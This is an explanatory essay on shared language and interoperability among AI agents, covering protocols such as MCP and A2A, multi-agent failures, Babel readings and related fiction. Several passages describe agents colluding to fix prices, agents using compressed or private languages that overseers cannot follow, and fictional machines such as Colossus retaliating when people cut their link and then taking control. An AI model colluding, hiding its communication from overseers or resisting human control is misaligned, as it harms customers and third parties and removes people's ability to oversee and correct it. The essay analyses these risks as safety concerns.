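# Shared Language and Interoperability Among AI Agents as a Safety Concern

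## How do AI agents share a language?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. Most current agents run on a language model, an AI system that has learned to predict text. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* that a language model alone can only write out a plan for a trip, whereas an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. To do that, the agent has to deal with the systems of railways and hotel chains, and increasingly those systems are agents too.

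A channel is any means by which one agent can send information to another, such as a network connection, a shared file or a public web page. A protocol is an agreed format and set of rules for exchanging messages between programs; email uses several. Interoperability is the ability of systems built by different developers to exchange messages and act on them correctly. Acting correctly matters most, since a message can arrive intact and still lead to the wrong action. Isolation is the opposite arrangement, in which agents run without any intended channel between them. Unintended channels may still exist, since two agents that edit the same document can leave each other notes whether or not anybody planned for it.

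How hard it is for agents to share a language depends on who controls them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes single agents, closed groups of agents under one operator's control, and open systems in which agents from many developers work together. The operator of a closed group can choose one format and write every agent's instructions. Nobody can do this in an open system, so the agents have to rely on whatever their developers happen to have in common.

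Coordination, cooperation and collusion are easy to confuse. Coordination is choosing actions that fit together, for good or bad ends. Cooperation is coordination that benefits all the parties, or all the people they serve. Collusion is coordination against the interests of the people the agents serve or of third parties. For example, suppose two haulage firms each run an agent. If the agents book the same loading bay for different hours, they have coordinated. If they put two half-empty loads on one truck and both customers pay less, they have cooperated. If they agree to quote everyone a higher price, they have colluded. The messages could look much alike in all three cases, with a proposal followed by an acceptance. The cases differ in who gains and who loses, which is one reason it is hard to judge the safety of a shared language from the language itself.

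### What two systems must have in common

When a shop's agent orders bottled water from a supplier's agent, the two systems need a connection so that the order reaches the right machine and that machine accepts it. They also need a common message format so that the supplier's software can pick out the product, quantity and date. Both agents must give the terms in the message the same meaning. They must also agree on the message's purpose, because "20, by 15 March" might be an order, a request for a price or a forecast.

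Suppose the shop's agent now sends the order. The connection works, the format is correct, and the supplier's software reads a product ("still water, 500 ml"), a quantity ("20") and a date. But the shop's agent counts in cases of 24 bottles and the supplier's agent counts in pallets of 60 cases, so the shop expects 480 bottles and the supplier loads 28,800. Neither system records an error, because the message followed the rules of the connection and the format. Faults in those lower layers are usually easy to detect because the message bounces or the software rejects it, but a fault of meaning tends to go unnoticed until the truck arrives.

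In the 1990s, Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, who were designing a language for software agents, pointed out in *KQML as an agent communication language* that a physicist and a car enthusiast understand velocity differently and need common terms before they can discuss "fast" cars, even if both speak English. They added that people also rely on a shared etiquette for asking questions and making requests, which software lacks until somebody supplies it.

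### The first agent languages

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort of ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The effort aimed to build large stores of knowledge that many programs could share and reuse. In *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, Finin, Fritzson and colleagues presented it as both a message format and a protocol for handling messages. An early design paper, *KQML*, divides the language into a communication layer for routing, a message layer for speech acts (things one does by speaking, such as asking or promising) and a content layer for the sentences themselves. A program could recognize a question without understanding what it was about. The same paper also addressed how an agent finds others to talk to, a problem that has come back since. It proposed facilitators, go-between programs that an agent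 could ask and that could in turn ask other facilitators.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an early standards body for agents, later developed a second language, FIPA-ACL. The foundation defined each type of message by the mental states behind it. For example, to "inform" another agent of something, an agent had to believe it and intend the other agent to believe it too.

Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, thought it was a mistake to define messages by the sender's mental state. Suppose the supplier's agent informs the shop that the water has shipped. Whether the agent used "inform" correctly would depend on what it believed when it sent the message. The shop can check whether the truck is coming but not what the agent believed, and a program from another company may contain nothing that clearly counts as a belief. Singh wrote in *A Social Semantics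 for Agent Communication Languages* that the beliefs and intentions of mixed groups of agents "cannot be uniformly determined". Nobody could then test whether an agent complied with the standard.

*Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1998) proposed defining the meaning of messages by the dealings between agents, not by what goes on inside each one. On this view, a promise to deliver by 15 March creates a public commitment, and anyone with a copy of the message can check whether the supplier kept it. Singh's objection to locating meaning inside the agent still holds. Current agents can explain themselves fluently and at length, but an explanation is another message, and the reader still has to decide whether to believe it.

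Singh also reported that agent languages had been used for years inside proprietary systems, but agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not talk to each other. One reason was that everyone needed a standard in order to check compliance, while particular applications needed their own dialects. Twenty years later, in the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) wrote more bluntly that the standard meanings were so broad that they rarely sufficed, and that developers added further meanings without documenting them. Two systems could therefore both conform to the same language while relying on assumptions known only to their engineers.

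### Ordinary language as a common medium

Language models let agents communicate without a committee first fixing a vocabulary, though they did not solve the problem that KQML's designers had set themselves. Models from different companies learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so they can read one another's English for much the same reason that they can read a person's. They can also translate between human languages, so an agent with instructions in Japanese can deal with an agent whose owner works in Portuguese. The shop's agent can add "cases, not pallets" to its order even though the order has no field for it, and the supplier's agent can write back with a question.

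That is a large gain in the layer where the water order failed, but it depends on interpretation. *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems*, in Communications of the ACM, draws on its author's work on mobile software agents for the internet some thirty-five years earlier. It considers it natural for models that converse with people to converse with each other, but warns that natural language is imprecise. People misunderstand it all the time, as when somebody asks for a glass of water and gets a flyswatter. The article proposes a controlled vocabulary for exchanges between agents and some means of confirming intent, which would revive much of the 1990s programme. Its argument is a conjecture from experience, with no experiment behind it, but the basic concern is sound. When an order leaves out the unit, a language model will often fill the gap with a plausible guess, and the supplier's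 reply may read just as smoothly when the guess is wrong.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the difficulty as one of grounding, the tie between words and actions in the world. Agents that coordinate through natural language need to tie the same words to the same actions. If one agent's "cancel" command refunds the customer and another's only stops the delivery, the two can agree to cancel an order and then do different things. Instead of words, models can also pass each other lists of numbers, which people can't read directly.

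### Connecting an agent to a tool

Two protocols now carry much of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its database or calendar sets up an MCP server, a program that offers a list of tools with a description of each. The language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the agent's software sends the call. The announcement of the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a very short example request, which names the method (a tool call), the tool (search), the argument ("otters") and the application that sent it. If the server needs more input, such as the user's consent to a cost, it replies that input is required, and the software repeats the call with the answer attached.

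The current version of MCP is named for its release date, 2026-07-28. Its main change was to drop the opening handshake and the continuing session. Each request now includes its protocol version, who is making it, and what the requesting software can handle, so any copy of a server can answer it. This makes MCP cheaper to run at scale. The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a rough measure because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the upward trend is clear. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog in November 2026, new versions will now appear every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

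### Connecting an agent to another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a protocol for connecting one AI agent to another. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes a planning agent that asks another company's agent, which it has never dealt with before, to find a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

1. The planner's software fetches the other agent's card, a small file that sits at a standard place on its owner's website. The card states who the agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to prove one's identity to it.
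2. The card lists the available types of connection in order of preference. The planner's software takes the first one it supports, and gives up if it supports none.
3. The planner sends a message, in this case a line of plain English with the request. Messages can also carry files, links or structured data.
4. The route agent opens a task with its own identification number and marks it as submitted, then as working. If it lacks some piece of information it marks the task as needing input and waits. The planner can check on progress at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or leave an address to which the route agent sends notices.
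5. The route agent attaches the route, which the protocol classes as an artifact, and marks the task as completed. A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected. After any of these endings it accepts no further messages, and a late one gets an error in reply.

For a trivial request the route agent may skip the task altogether and send back a single message.

During these steps, the planner never sees how the route agent reached its answer, or what tools, memory, model or plan it used. This is deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to like this. The design also avoids the problem Singh found in FIPA-ACL, because "completed" and "failed" are entries in a record that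 both sides can see, and no one has to work out what either agent believed.

A2A defines how agents connect and the format of their messages, and its task states specify part of the purpose of an exchange. But it doesn't define English phrases such as "avoid tolls", so the language models at either end have to work out whether that rules out a paid express lane on an otherwise free road. The specification's introduction says A2A provides "a common language and interaction model", and "interaction model" is the more exact description.

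The two protocols complement each other, and the same agent often uses both. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a retail store whose inventory agent checks stock levels in a database through MCP. When a product runs low, the inventory agent alerts the store's order agent, which then buys more from the suppliers' agents through A2A.

### Who runs the protocols

Google gave up sole control of A2A within months. In June 2025, the Linux Foundation announced that it would host the project (Linux Foundation, 2025), and in August IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A. The first stable version, 1.0, was finalized on 12 March 2026. It was still the working version in November, when the *A2A Connector Release Notes* from MuleSoft, a business software company, listed it for that month's update.

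MCP also moved to the Linux Foundation, which set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with founding contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists MCP as one of those contributions. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation had by then grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

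So a single body whose members include direct competitors now hosts both leading standards. The foundation counts more than 150 organizations behind A2A, though an organization can back a standard without using it much. But some of the uses it reports are substantial. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the phone maker Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its operating system, to the agents inside other companies' apps. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so that users can start a call or send a message through those assistants.

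### Why builders adopt a standard

Simple arithmetic explains much of this enthusiasm. If *n* systems each have a private format, connecting every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 two-way translators. With a common format, each system needs only one adapter, so the total is *n*.

| Systems | Translators between private formats | Adapters to a common format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

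Three systems need either three translators, one for each pair, or three adapters to a common format, so the format saves nothing. A hundred systems need 4,950 translators but only 100 adapters, and adding another system takes one more adapter instead of a hundred more translators. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the same problem in practice. Engineers in finance and supply chains found that agents from different frameworks could not hand over work without custom code for each pairing, and that the cost came from these connections rather than from the agents.

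The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of standards because it assumes that every system needs to talk to every other, which is seldom true, and that the standard never changes. Ghumare notes that almost all the A2A guides from 2025, including Ghumare's own, are now wrong in their details. A request that doesn't state its version is treated as version 0.3, and an agent that supports only 1.0 will refuse it. Builders can avoid this by supporting both versions, but then they have to maintain both. An adapter converts formats, so it would not have solved the earlier problem with the cases and pallets.

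If a hundred agents each have an adapter for a common standard, 4,950 pairs of agents can exchange messages, including pairs that nobody had in mind when writing the adapters. With private formats, a link between two agents existed only because someone had built it, presumably for a reason. A common standard lets agents communicate before anyone has a reason to connect them, and there may never be one. Builders can still restrict access, and many do.

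### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by what goals the agents have and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would have served them. The researchers define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could be improved for at least one party without making another worse off, so it covers overfishing and lawsuits as well as war. Collusion occurs when agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead.

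Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, on American driving practice, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another copy on Indian practice, where drivers pull over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sound rule, but the 77.5% failure rate doesn't indicate how often such clashes happen on real roads, because the setup nearly guaranteed them.

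A shared language should prevent this sort of failure when agents want exactly the same thing and are able to talk. The same report observes that only one agent then needs to announce what it will do, and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie or deviate. But there may be no time to talk in a split-second emergency, and in unfamiliar situations agents may not realise that there is anything to agree on.

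Communication has a less certain effect on conflict. One of the report's examples is a personal assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user but leaves everyone else worse off. The harm does not come from a misunderstanding, and a common protocol would let the assistant book faster. But agents that can talk can also bargain and settle disputes that would otherwise harm both sides. Making each agent faithful to its own user does not remove the problem, because users' interests conflict. In collusion, agents can use a communication channel to agree on a price. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may grow worse, because in those cases the agents' goals diverge from the outcome people want.

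Meanwhile, developers still mostly test their systems one at a time, a problem the report noted in early 2025. An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently with other agents, and testing it alone will not reveal this. Two separate questions remain: whether sharing a language makes agents better at coordinating, and, if it does, whether that makes people safer or less safe.

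## What does the Tower of Babel story claim, and does it fit machines?

People who worry about machines with a common language often cite the Tower of Babel, a nine-verse story in Genesis. The whole earth has one language. Migrants settle on a plain in Shinar, in modern southern Iraq, and learn to fire bricks. They decide to build a city and a tower that reaches the sky, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. In verse 6, God observes that they are one people with one language, that "this is only the beginning of what they will do", and that nothing they plan will now be beyond them. God confuses their language so that they cannot understand one another, and scatters them across the earth, and they stop building the city. The story ends with a pun linking the city's name, Babel (Babylon), to a Hebrew verb for mixing or confusing.

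The builders in the story lose only their common home and their ability to understand each other. They keep their bricks, kilns and skills, and nobody knocks the tower down. The story probably appeals to engineers because it looks like a claim about what limits a group. But the narrator never explains what was wrong with the project. A post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, points out that the tower's height can't have been the trouble, because God had to come down to see it. Middleton (2012), in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*, calls verse 6 the only clue to what troubles God, and readers have interpreted it in very different ways.

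### What was wrong with the city?

The oldest and most familiar answer is pride. It appears in Jubilees, a Jewish retelling of Genesis from around 200 BCE, and later in Milton's *Paradise Lost* and most children's Bibles. The builders want fame and a tower that reaches heaven. Middleton, a biblical scholar, doubts that they meant to attack heaven. The tower was probably a ziggurat, a stepped temple tower, which Mesopotamians built for gods to descend to earth rather than for people to climb to heaven.

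Another answer starts from Genesis 9:1, where God tells Noah's family after the flood to multiply and fill the earth. The builders of Babel want to stay put, which the first-century historian Josephus took for disobedience. According to *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026), the medieval commentator Nachmanides also contrasted Babel with the blessing to spread out. On this reading, a single language is a problem because it helps to keep everyone in one place.

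Theodore Hiebert, an Old Testament scholar, argued in 2007 that the story contains no punishment and instead explains the origin of the world's languages and cultures, which God wants to be diverse. He bases this partly on translation. The Christian Century's *Is the Tower of Babel wobbling?* reports his view that the verb usually translated as "confuse" literally means "mix", as in a recipe, and that "disperse" would be more neutral than "scatter". The scholars Walter Brueggemann and Richard Elliott Friedman were broadly sympathetic. Ronald Hendel of Berkeley disagreed, because God reverses the builders' deeds and hopes one after another in the second half of the story, which is hard to read as neutral. Middleton takes a position in between and sees a judgment that also sets people free.

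That freedom would be freedom from an empire. Christoph Uehlinger, another biblical scholar, connected the "one language" of verse 1 with Assyrian kings who boasted of imposing their speech on the peoples they conquered. Middleton quotes one such king, Sargon II, as claiming to have made populations with "strange tongues" accept "a single voice". The builders' "come, let us build ... lest we are scattered" also resembles Pharaoh's words in Exodus just before he enslaves the Israelites. If the resemblance is deliberate, the builders' power threatens other people, not God, and a single language is dangerous because it makes those people easier to rule. The nineteenth-century rabbi known as the Netziv thought the tower began as a symbol of safety after the flood and became a means of controlling even the people who built it. 18Forty's *Tower of Babel and the Machine* applies his interpretation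 to modern technology.

Genesis 10, the chapter before the Babel story, makes it harder to treat one language as humanity's natural state, because it already lists Noah's descendants by their lands and languages. Middleton considers several ways to reconcile the two chapters. The Babel story may be a flashback, or it may describe a local episode in which one people resisted the general spread, or an attempt to return to one language after many had appeared. "All the earth" may even be ironic, mocking Babylonians who thought they were the whole world.

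The other text is Acts 2 in the New Testament, where the Holy Spirit comes to the followers of Jesus at Pentecost and a crowd from many countries understands them, each person in their native language. Christians have long read this as an answer to Babel. But UPF's *From Babel to Pentecost* notes that people understand each other through their different languages, without regaining the common language they lost. Church Life Journal's *The Mystery of Language and the Mystery of Pentecost* asks whether the confusion of languages was a good thing, since it made translation possible.

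A warning about AI based on Babel would mean different things under different readings of the story. Someone who thinks the builders' sin was pride will worry about the ambition of AI companies. Someone who reads it as a story about empire will ask who controls the common language and who has to use it. If Hiebert is right, the story is not a warning against a common language, though having many languages is still presented as better.

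### How people have applied Babel to computers

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences programme at the Rockefeller Foundation, hoped that computers would undo Babel. In *Translation*, Weaver (1949) pictured people in tall closed towers on a common foundation, shouting to each other and barely managing to communicate. They could talk easily if they went down to the shared basement, which stood for an undiscovered universal language beneath all human ones. A computer might translate Chinese into Arabic by going down from Chinese to the universal language and then up to Arabic. Weaver had earlier proposed machine translation to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for the idea to be very hopeful.

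Six years later Weaver wrote the foreword to the first major book on machine translation, and titled the foreword "The New Tower". He wrote that the researchers were building a "Tower of Anti-Babel", which would take people part of the way back to a time of "simplicity and power" when they could all talk freely. In verse 6, God acts against the builders' power, which Weaver wanted to recover. The US government evidently liked the prospect, and spent $20 million on machine translation at seventeen institutions between 1956 and 1965, according to Slater's *Crypto-Monolingualism*.

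Slater thinks the metaphor reveals the programme's attitude to language, because treating a Russian article as English in a strange code means treating everything particular to Russian as noise. Lynne Bowker, a translation scholar who profiled Weaver for the translators' magazine Circuit (2012), is more sympathetic. Weaver wanted machines to convey the essential content of technical documents, never expected perfect results, and collected 160 translations of *Alice in Wonderland* in 42 languages. He is hard to see as an enemy of linguistic variety. Slater's criticism of the programme still has some force, because a method that works only on the parts of language that carry over in translation will tend to reward people for writing with only those parts.

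Engineers who build agents have mostly taken Weaver's side, often without mentioning the Bible. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) says that the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the main protocols, exists to stop agents from splitting into "incompatible vendor silos". *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) defines the "Tower of Babel problem" as what happens when otherwise identical agents end up communicating in different languages and coordinate worse as a result. In one of its tests, agents scored each other, and Greek-speaking and Turkish-speaking agents each rated the other group about one standard deviation below agents that used Western European languages. This bias in scoring differs from the failure to understand in the Babel story. It suggests that agents can read each other's languages and still work together badly because of them.

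Other writers worry more about removing language barriers than about the barriers themselves. Seargeant, in *Lost in translation*, warns that real-time speech translation could tear societies apart instead of bringing harmony. The blog post *AI and The Modern Tower Of Babel* is more pessimistic, warning that AI will reduce all the world's languages to the single language of mathematics while models learn increasingly from each other's output and drift away from reality. Neither offers much evidence, but both recognize that a common medium can erode the things it connects.

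Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026, warns that the AI race could become a new Babel. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises the danger as an achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. The encyclical's alternative is the biblical repair of Jerusalem's walls under Nehemiah, in which each family took responsibility for its own section.

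Polonetsky and Tene, who write on privacy law, answered with rabbinic readings. In one old legend, the tower grew so tall that it took a year to carry a brick to the top, and the builders sat down and wept when a brick fell but kept working when a worker fell to his death. Polonetsky and Tene also take the empire reading seriously, and so distrust a single global framework for AI, even a well-meant one. Their last worry, the closest to agents that talk among themselves, is that markets and infrastructure that AI systems design and run could become unintelligible to the people who live with them.

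AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thought to AI ethics, also applies the story to people. It compares the confusion of tongues to the dispute between those who want to speed up AI development and those who want to make AI safe. In its account, this dispute hinders cooperation on safety while development continues.

*The Tower Keeps Rising*, a July 2026 essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, applies the story to a smaller and more concrete case, large software projects in which AI agents write most of the code. Ronacher treats the developers' common understanding of how the system works and why as the project's shared language. Much of that understanding used to come from friction. A programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code had to read it and ask questions, and the two would often discover that they no longer agreed about what it did. Now three developers can ask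 agents to add a login system, add caching and rebuild the database without needing to talk to each other. Each change may be reasonable by itself. Ronacher writes that "the tower does not fall, it just keeps rising", whereas in Genesis the work stops when the builders can no longer understand each other.

Ronacher's essay draws on experience and includes no measurements. Its agents do not confer with each other, so it is not evidence about what a shared language does for them. In Ronacher's projects, and in the future that Polonetsky and Tene fear, the people who are supposed to be in charge lose track of what is happening. This reverses the Genesis story, in which the builders lose their common language while God understands everything.

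### The story as an argument

Those who cite Babel in debates about AI seldom spell out the reasoning. It takes five premises:

1. The builders share one language.
2. They have a joint project.
3. Language is what limits the project. With it they can do almost anything, and without it very little.
4. Someone outside the group can confuse the language.
5. Confusion stops the work.

If all five hold, an outsider who fears the project has a simple way to end it. For AI, the advice would be to avoid giving agents a common language, or at least to keep the power to take it away.

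The first premise requires agents from different makers to interpret the same message in the same way. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that most existing systems communicate mainly in human language, though they doubt that it is the right medium. Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents*, describe a standard that wraps such messages in a lightweight common envelope that existing connections can carry. Formal vocabularies differ more between systems. According to *MOD-X* (2025), agent protocols describe abilities in incompatible terms, so an agent may fail to recognize that another offers what it needs.

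A common language for agents may also be hard for people to follow. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested a compressed style of writing called BabelTele on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 working as a pair. The pair used 44% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and kept 99.7% of their score on the task, but the compressed text was harder for humans to read. The argument in Genesis depends on God understanding the builders, because an outsider who can't follow them will not know when to step in.

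The builders of Babel share a project from the start. Nobody in the story bargains, dissents or holds out for a better share, so it never shows how a common language would bring together people with different aims. For the second premise to fit AI, agents would need a common goal. A company can give one to all the agents it runs. Agents that serve different customers mostly start with different goals, however well they understand each other. They might talk each other into a joint project, honest or otherwise, but they would have to use language to agree on a goal, which the builders in Genesis never need to do.

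If the agents do have a common goal, the third premise requires that they fail when they can't understand one another, even with enough skill, computing power and permission to act, and succeed once they can. This is the most testable part of the argument, because researchers can give the same agents the same task with and without a communication channel and compare the results. The results may well differ by task. Agents writing different parts of a large program need to know what the others are doing, but agents searching separate piles of documents hardly need to communicate until the end. Factors other than communication can also limit a project. For example, an agent without access to a bank account can't spend the money in it, however well it communicates.

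Easy translation mainly weakens the fourth premise. Weaver's towers were separate because translating between languages took scarce human labour. A language model can translate with almost none, and an agent that can write software may also be able to write the adapter between two formats. If an outsider only changed the message format, or gave every company its own vocabulary, the agents could therefore often work around the change themselves. To do what God does at Babel, the outsider would have to change what the builders understand. For AI this would mean retraining the models, which each developer can do only to its own. People would also lose their means of directing the agents, because they give them instructions in the same English that the agents use with each other.

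Even if agents' language were successfully confused, their work might not stop. In a legend that the medieval commentator Rashi cites, a worker at the tower asks for an axe after God's intervention, his partner hands him a shovel, and the first man attacks him. Work halts there because the misunderstanding leads to violence. Software is more likely to continue despite a misunderstanding, just as the order for bottled water went through despite the mix-up over units. Ronacher's tower rises in much the same way. The fifth premise therefore holds only if agents notice that they have stopped understanding each other and then stop work, or if the work cannot continue without understanding. Translation weakens this premise too, because agents that notice a misunderstanding can try to repair it and go on.

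The argument leaves out the order of events in the text. God announces the confusion of language in verse 7, but the builders stop building in verse 8, after God scatters them. The narrator doesn't say whether the confusion or the scattering stopped the builders. For AI agents, scattering would mean cutting the channels between them, and translation doesn't help an agent that has no channel to any other. If scattering stopped them, the story supports isolating agents more than giving them different languages.

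The five premises also do not explain why the work should stop. Verse 6 leaves that open, which is why readings of the story differ so much. The question matters in practice because confusing the agents' language would prevent useful cooperation as well as harmful cooperation. Two haulage firms whose agents could no longer understand each other would be unable to fix prices or to combine their half-empty loads on one truck.

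## What do other stories and past attempts at common languages suggest?

In Genesis, God decides what to do about a people with one language. Several twentieth-century writers imagined engineers and politicians dealing with the same problem, and they disagreed about the outcome. In one story a common language unites machines against people, and in another it sets everybody fighting each other. In real life, some people tried to build a common language for the sake of peace, and others kept people from sharing a language in order to keep them enslaved.

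### National robots

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot". In the play, a company on an island makes artificial workers and sells them everywhere as labourers and soldiers. In the second act, the managers learn that robots in Le Havre have founded an organization, appealed to robots throughout the world, and seized firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. When the mail boat arrives exactly on time, the managers take this as proof that the revolt has failed, and Domin, who runs the company, announces how he will prevent another. He promises a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language. The robots will be "complete strangers to each other", he says, and with a little encouragement from the company they will hate each other for ages to come.

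Domin wants to add hatred to Babel's confusion of languages, because he doesn't trust the confusion to work alone. The audience never finds out whether his plan would have worked, because minutes later another manager brings in one of the leaflets that were the boat's only cargo. In it, the robots' first international organization orders all robots to kill mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and return to work.

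The play contains a theory about shared language, but the man who holds it has just misjudged everything else that morning. The other characters have different theories. Dr. Gall, a scientist at the factory, confesses that he secretly made some robots more irritable. Busman, who keeps the accounts, answers that Gall changed only a few hundred, about one in a million, and blames the number of robots instead. Gall also blames Europe's governments for teaching robots to fight, and regrets making their faces so alike. When Domin asks whether different faces would have helped, Gall says only that the sight would have been less awful.

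Dividing machines by language might also make life worse for the people caught between two groups of them, even if it protected humanity from a united revolt. Earlier in the act, a newspaper reports that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders. Robots that belonged to rival countries and hated each other would have suited such commanders very well.

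### Cutting the link

The British writer D. F. Jones published the novel *Colossus* in 1966, and a film followed in 1970. In the story, the United States gives a computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear weapons and then discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian. Hachette Australia's page for the novel focuses on Colossus's request to communicate with Guardian. The request alarms Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, who thinks the computer shouldn't be able to ask for anything. In the film, Forbin is more relaxed and thinks contact may even be a good idea.

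The two machines have little in common at first. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a page on a University of Southern California website, notes that Colossus is centralized and Guardian is decentralized. They develop a common language through mathematics, which serves them much like Weaver's shared basement. According to *Colossus*, an essay on the film from the same university, they start with simple sums, move on through advanced calculus, and arrive at an "intersystem language" that only they can follow.

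The American and Soviet leaders then cut the connection at the same moment. According to the film reviewers at Horror Guys, neither government knows what the machines are telling each other, and the president fears that one of them will give away a secret. Colossus warns that "action will be taken" and launches a missile at the Soviet Union. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* also says that the machines punish the two countries for cutting the link. The governments restore it, and the machines join their systems and rule the world. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* describes two machines that collude and merge under the name Unity, whereas in the university essay Colossus uses the connection to take over its rival and destroy it.

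In the film, the machines' private language does no harm until people cut the line, and cutting it is dangerous only because the machines control the missiles. The university essay objects that the plot requires both superpowers to have given up control of their weapons irrevocably. If either had kept an off switch, its leaders could have cut the line safely. People nevertheless cite the film as a warning against letting machines develop a private language, and newspapers told the story of Facebook's chatbots in 2017 in much the same way.

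Agents would retaliate over a cut link only if they wanted the link enough to fight for it, noticed that people had cut it, and had some way of hurting those people. The first condition is the hardest to judge in a real system. The third depends partly on what people let the agents control, and the order of those decisions matters. Forbin's government gave its computer control of the missiles before considering what other systems it might talk to.

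### A language that infects

Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) treats the confusion of languages as a rescue. "Maybe Babel was the best thing that ever happened to us," the hacker Hiro concludes after asking a library program about the theories of a researcher named Lagos. A programmer's website reproduces their conversation as *The nam-shub of Enki* (2014). Lagos thought that everyone in ancient Sumer spoke one language, which happened to be ideal for spreading viruses of the mind, so a virus released there would reach everybody. In his account, a priest named Enki then composed a *nam-shub*, a speech with magical force, that left its hearers unable to process Sumerian. Languages had tended to converge before this, and afterwards they tended to drift apart.

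According to EBSCO's summary of the novel, the old language also kept people in a static culture because it gave access to deep structures in the brain that control individuals. This resembles the reading of Babel as a story about empire.

Everyone in the novel can understand Sumerian, so an infection can spread across any border. Sumerian can also change the people who hear it, and this separate property causes the harm. Hiro is at risk because he has learned binary code. In a passage quoted in *The Power of Language in Snow Crash and Babel 17*, Lagos warns him that learning it formed new pathways in his brain, and tells him not to stare into any bitmaps. The same image would not harm someone who had never learned the code. People can't really catch a virus from a sentence, but the idea is less fanciful for AI agents, since an agent can mistake text that it reads for an instruction.

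The novel describes a second defence, the "informational hygiene" that Lagos credits to the ancient Hebrews. They relied on a fixed written text and copied it very carefully, which gave a virus less chance to get in. This protection came from checking the copies, so everyone could keep reading the same language.

Stephenson's history is mostly invented. Sumerian did die out as a spoken language, but scholars and priests kept using it for centuries, as the library program tells Hiro. The poem about Enki is also real, and Stephenson uses a translation in which Enki splits a single human language into many. Some later translators put the lines in the future tense and read them as a promise that Enki will turn many languages into one.

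### Perfect translation

The Babel fish in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (BBC radio, 1978; novel, 1979) is a small creature that lets anyone who puts it in an ear instantly understand any language. According to the entry on the fish, which Crooked Timber's *Political Science Fiction* (2005) quotes at length, it caused "more and bloodier wars" than anything else in creation because it removed all barriers to communication.

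Adams wrote this as a joke and gave no mechanism, but one is easy to suggest. Two peoples who can't understand each other may each imagine that the other is friendly, or at least not know what it is planning. A treaty may hold because its two versions are vague in different places. With perfect translation, the two sides discover that they really do disagree. Čapek has a similar exchange near the end of *R.U.R.* Helena, Domin's wife, had asked Gall to make the robots more human, hoping they would understand people and stop hating them. Domin replies that "Nobody can hate man more than man."

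The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Universal Translator* mentions a 1991 *Star Trek* episode with the opposite problem. The translator renders every word correctly, but outsiders can't understand the speakers, who talk entirely in allusions to their own history. This is closer than Adams's story to the water order that went wrong over cases and pallets. Adams's story is a stronger challenge to optimism about shared language, because the translation in it works.

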